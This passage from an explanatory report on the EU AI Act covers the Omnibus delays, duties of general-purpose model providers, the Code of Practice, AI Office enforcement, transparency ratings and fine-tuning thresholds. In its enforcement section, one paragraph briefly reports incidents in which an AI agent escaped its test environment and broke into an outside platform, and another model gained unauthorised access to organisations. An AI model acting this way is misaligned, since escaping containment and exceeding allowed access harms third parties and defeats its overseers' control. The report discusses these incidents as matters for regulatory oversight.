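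The rule suits machines better than software, which vendors update often. According to Orrick, an older system loses its exemption once someone has "substantially modified" it. That test depends partly on the original conformity assessment, which an older tool will never have had, so it is unclear how large a model update has to be to end the exemption. An employer signing a contract in 2027 should ask when the tool launched and require the vendor to say when an update brings it under the Act. Data protection and discrimination law apply to the tool whether or not the Act does.

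Providers and deployers of older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. The legal text limits this deadline to high-risk systems, although Orrick's summary applies it to "any type of AI system".

### Other changes, and the dispute over delay

The Omnibus also narrowed the product route to high-risk status. A component used only for convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Machinery moves almost entirely to its own regulation, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that regulation by 2 August 2028.

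The national authority still supervises an employer that buys a CV-ranking tool, even if the AI Office supervises the vendor because the vendor built the tool on its own general-purpose model.

In 2025 a group of businesses asked for a two-year pause in an open letter, and civil-society organisations wrote to oppose one. According to Gibson Dunn's *EU AI Act Omnibus Agreement*, implementation was visibly off track by the end of that year. The Commission proposed a conditional delay on 19 November, and Armangau (2025), in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, reported that experts and members of the European Parliament regretted the retreat. According to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*, Parliament nevertheless voted for a delay by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, and introduced fixed dates.

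The Omnibus delayed the requirements by sixteen months for Annex III systems and twelve for regulated products, which was less than businesses had asked for. Their best argument was that standards and national authorities were late, and the recitals of the Omnibus accept it. Without standards, a provider could do the work and still not know whether an authority would consider it sufficient. But the delay disadvantages the people these systems assess. Job applicants, for example, wait sixteen months longer for the Act's protections, and the exemption for older tools could extend that wait indefinitely.

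The final dates apply even if the standards are not ready. The recitals only say that the Commission should have supporting measures in place in time. A vendor that waits for the last standard before starting on its risk analysis and test data could therefore miss the December 2027 deadline.

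## General-purpose models and the companies that build on them

Most companies that sell or use AI systems build on a language model from a developer such as OpenAI, Google or Mistral instead of training their own. Much of what they know about their product comes from that developer. Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act therefore give providers of general-purpose models separate duties, which have applied to new models since August 2025.

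The Commission published guidelines in July 2025 on which models these rules cover. According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. Operations are the computer's individual calculations, and their total is the training compute.

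### What every model provider owes

Article 53 requires the provider to write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and to give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. The provider must also give companies that build the model into their own systems enough information to understand the model's abilities and limits and to meet their own duties. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to recognise when rightsholders have opted out of the use of their work for training. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training, using a template from the AI Office.

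Only the training summary has to be public, and many providers have done it badly. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, searched for these summaries when enforcement started. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives most of them a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Most providers said they had used Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, without saying which version. None listed the websites it had crawled, although the template asks for them. More providers now publish a summary, and the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* reports 80 in total.

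Providers of free and open-source models do not have to write the technical documentation or the information for companies that build on the model. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. Trustible overstated the exemption in 2024 when it wrote that open-source models were "technically exempt from the GPAI requirements". To qualify, a provider must publish the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and information on its architecture and use. The licence must also let anyone use, change and pass on the model, so one that allows only research use does not qualify. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

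### What systemic risk adds

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission. Article 55 also requires the provider to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, where testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour. Under the same article, the provider must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the authorities, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from theft and attack.

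Slaughter and May think the compute threshold could be both too wide and too narrow. More and more models will pass it, but a small "student" model can learn many of a large "teacher" model's abilities without reaching the threshold, because the guidelines do not count the teacher's training compute. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but only if it is general-purpose. A specialised model for finding security flaws in critical software would fall outside the systemic-risk rules however dangerous it was. A customer should therefore not take a model's lack of systemic-risk status as evidence that it is safe.

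### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice turns these duties into more specific commitments. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and the European Commission says there were more than 1,400 participants. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for those whose models carry systemic risk.

The main tool in the Transparency chapter is the Model Documentation Form, which collects the required information in one place. According to the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter of the Code of Practice* (2025), the form marks each item as intended for downstream providers (companies that build the model into their own systems), the AI Office or national authorities. Signatories also commit to publishing a contact point for requests, and Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that they must give downstream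 providers the information they need within 14 days.

In the Copyright chapter, signatories promise not to bypass paywalls when they collect training data and to obey robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may not copy from a website. The Safety and Security chapter requires a written framework for managing systemic risks and a report on each model before release. It also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

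The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* currently lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and has to show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). The large Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

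The Commission promises signatories of the Code a simpler way to show compliance, with enforcement focused on whether they keep to it. For the first year, until 2 August 2026, it also treated signatories as acting in good faith if they had not yet carried out every commitment. Under Article 101, the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

Signing the Code has a limited benefit. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and Slaughter and May doubt that it would protect a signatory after a major incident. They also find that the Act's codes appear to go beyond the law in many areas, especially copyright, although the Commission maintains that this Code adds no obligations. A provider can comply without signing, but must explain its own method to the AI Office. Business customers probably benefit most from the 14-day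 deadline that a supplier accepts by signing.

### How the AI Office has used its powers

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55.

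Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers stop people, or AI, from stealing their models, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies, including developers that had not published a training summary, about copyright. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to respond.

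Two security incidents have since raised the question of how far these powers reach. The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews story, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office sent both companies requests because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Google reported a similar incident in September (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

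Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market, but it does not exclude testing in real-world conditions, and under the recitals, providers should manage systemic risk throughout a model's life. The Commission's case looks stronger for a model that was already on sale in the EU than for an unreleased one. If the exclusion covers unreleased models, the Act has a serious gap, since a model can do harm before anyone sells it.

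*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman mentioned the power to recall models when a journalist asked about the OpenAI incidents. The steps reported up to early December were requests for information, not fines or recalls. A company that depends on a single model should still know how to replace it.

### Trustible's transparency ratings

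Gamino-Cheong does not appear to have commented publicly on the Code. Trustible's main work on general-purpose models is a set of transparency ratings, and both published versions predate the Code.

The first version, from April 2024, covered 21 families of language models. Trustible drew up 30 criteria from Articles 53 and 55 and their annexes, then checked each developer's public documents against them. Some criteria were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the developer published an acceptable use policy. Others were rated on four levels, from "Unknown" to "High". "Medium" usually meant that a customer had enough information to judge whether the model suited a task, and Trustible thought this level would satisfy the Act.

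All models with downloadable weights scored at least Medium overall. Claude 3, Gemini 1.5 and Mistral-Large received the lowest rating for information about their training data. Only OLMo and Aya had fully public datasets and clear accounts of how their developers had prepared them.

The second version, in April 2025, covered 39 models and added a separate grade for the AI Act. *How Will the Next Economic Downturn Impact AI Adoption?*, the Trustible newsletter issue that announced it, listed OLMo models as highest, at 80%, and Grok 2 and 3 as lowest, at 25%. Nearly a quarter of the models scored 10% or less on training data, and scores fell from one generation of models to the next.

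Other researchers have also found low transparency. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies rather than individual models. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier (Stanford, 2025). The researchers changed their criteria in between, so the fall alone does not show that companies became more secretive.

Trustible's ratings reflect what developers publish reasonably well, but they are a poor guide to legal compliance. In 2024 the company announced that most models "would not comply" with the Act's transparency requirements. However, Article 53 lets a provider give most of the information privately to authorities and downstream providers, so a developer that publishes very little could still comply. Trustible acknowledged that developers might share more in confidence, but it had found no public contact point or procedure for asking. The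 Code now provides for a contact point, at least for signatories.

### What documentation can tell a customer

Trustible argues that customers learn most about a model from information about its training data, such as whether the data includes much text in their language or any specialist medical literature. Many companies try to infer this by questioning the model, which Trustible considers an incomplete substitute. Trustible's advice is sound for choosing which models to test, but a description of the data cannot show how well a model will do a customer's own task.

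Documentation should also show when a model has changed. Trustible gives the example of GPT-4o, which gained powerful image generation in 2025 but kept the same name. A company that had approved the older version for writing text could find staff using it to imitate a film studio's style, with new copyright risks. This example is a good practical argument for the version numbers Trustible wants and the continuing reviews Gamino-Cheong recommends.

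Trustible also found that developers rarely use public tools to evaluate their models, so customers cannot easily compare the results. In its first ratings, it found no description of the other software that may operate between the user and the largest models. A customer should therefore test a model through the same service it intends to use.

### When fine-tuning makes a company a model provider

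A company that fine-tunes a model trains it further on its own data, which can make the company a provider. Prompts and retrieval involve no further training, so they do not have this effect. Endal and colleagues explain that a modification matters if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines use training compute as the main indicator of such a change. According to Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), the company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute.

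Suppose the original training took 10^25 operations and a company's fine-tuning takes 10^21.

- The threshold is 10^25 ÷ 3, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.
- The fine-tuning uses 10^21 ÷ 10^25 = 0.0001, or 0.01% of the original compute.
- It is therefore about 3,300 times too small to make the company a model provider.

Engineers commonly estimate training compute as six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token (a piece of text) used in training. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on about 2.4 billion tokens, already a large collection for most businesses, would take 10^21 operations. Reaching the threshold would take about 8 trillion tokens. The European Commission therefore expects companies that fine-tune models to become providers only in exceptional cases.

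Many developers do not publish their training compute. If the company cannot know or estimate the original figure, the guidelines set a fixed threshold. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is one third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, the same as in the example. For any other general-purpose model, it is one third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22. Fine-tuning with 10^21 operations is below both thresholds.

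A company that passes the threshold must provide documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary, but only for its modification. If the original model carried systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 duties for the modified model.

Many modifications fall below the threshold, and Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must update the model's documentation after one. The firm infers that the original provider remains responsible, even though fine-tuning on new data can introduce different biases. That provider may never have seen the new data, so the company that fine-tuned the model should record what data it used, what it changed and how it tested the result. Fine-tuning can also make a company the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, which has no compute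 threshold.

### Using someone else's model

Article 53 gives companies that build a model into their own AI system a right to information. A retailer that builds a customer chatbot on a language model and runs it under its own name has this right, but an employer that only buys a finished CV-ranking tool does not and depends on its contract with the vendor for information.

Annex XII lists the information a downstream provider can expect, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, its technical limits, and the type and origin of its training data. The list does not include training compute, so a company that fine-tunes a model may well need the fallback thresholds. The table includes some useful requests that go beyond the annex.

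| Question | Request from the supplier | Test in the company |
|---|---|---|
| Is the use allowed? | Licence, acceptable use policy and any exclusion of use in the EU | Compare the terms with the planned use |
| Does the training data suit the task? | Type, origin and languages of the data | Typical questions in every language customers use |
| Is it accurate enough? | Evaluation results and how the supplier obtained them | Real cases with known answers that are not in the training data |
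| Does it treat people differently? | Known biases and results for different groups | Pairs of cases that differ only in one detail, such as a name |
| Has the model changed? | Exact version, description of changes and notice of updates | The same set of cases after every update |

A company has good reason to check a model's licence before testing the model. If a developer outside the EU has clearly excluded use in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the model's provider, according to Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider*. The company would then be responsible for the Article 53 documentation for a model it did not train.

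If the supplier does not answer, the company should first send a written request that cites Article 53(1)(b) and, if the supplier has signed the Code, the Code's 14-day deadline. The supplier may protect trade secrets. If its model was on the EU market before August 2025, these duties do not apply until August 2027, and an open-source provider may have no duty to answer. In other cases the company can complain to the AI Office, which has opened a reporting channel for downstream providers, though a complaint may not produce the missing information before a product launch.

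The company then has to decide whether its own tests are enough. They probably are for a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours. A company building a tool that ranks job applicants also needs the information to write its own technical documentation, and should choose another model if it cannot get that information.
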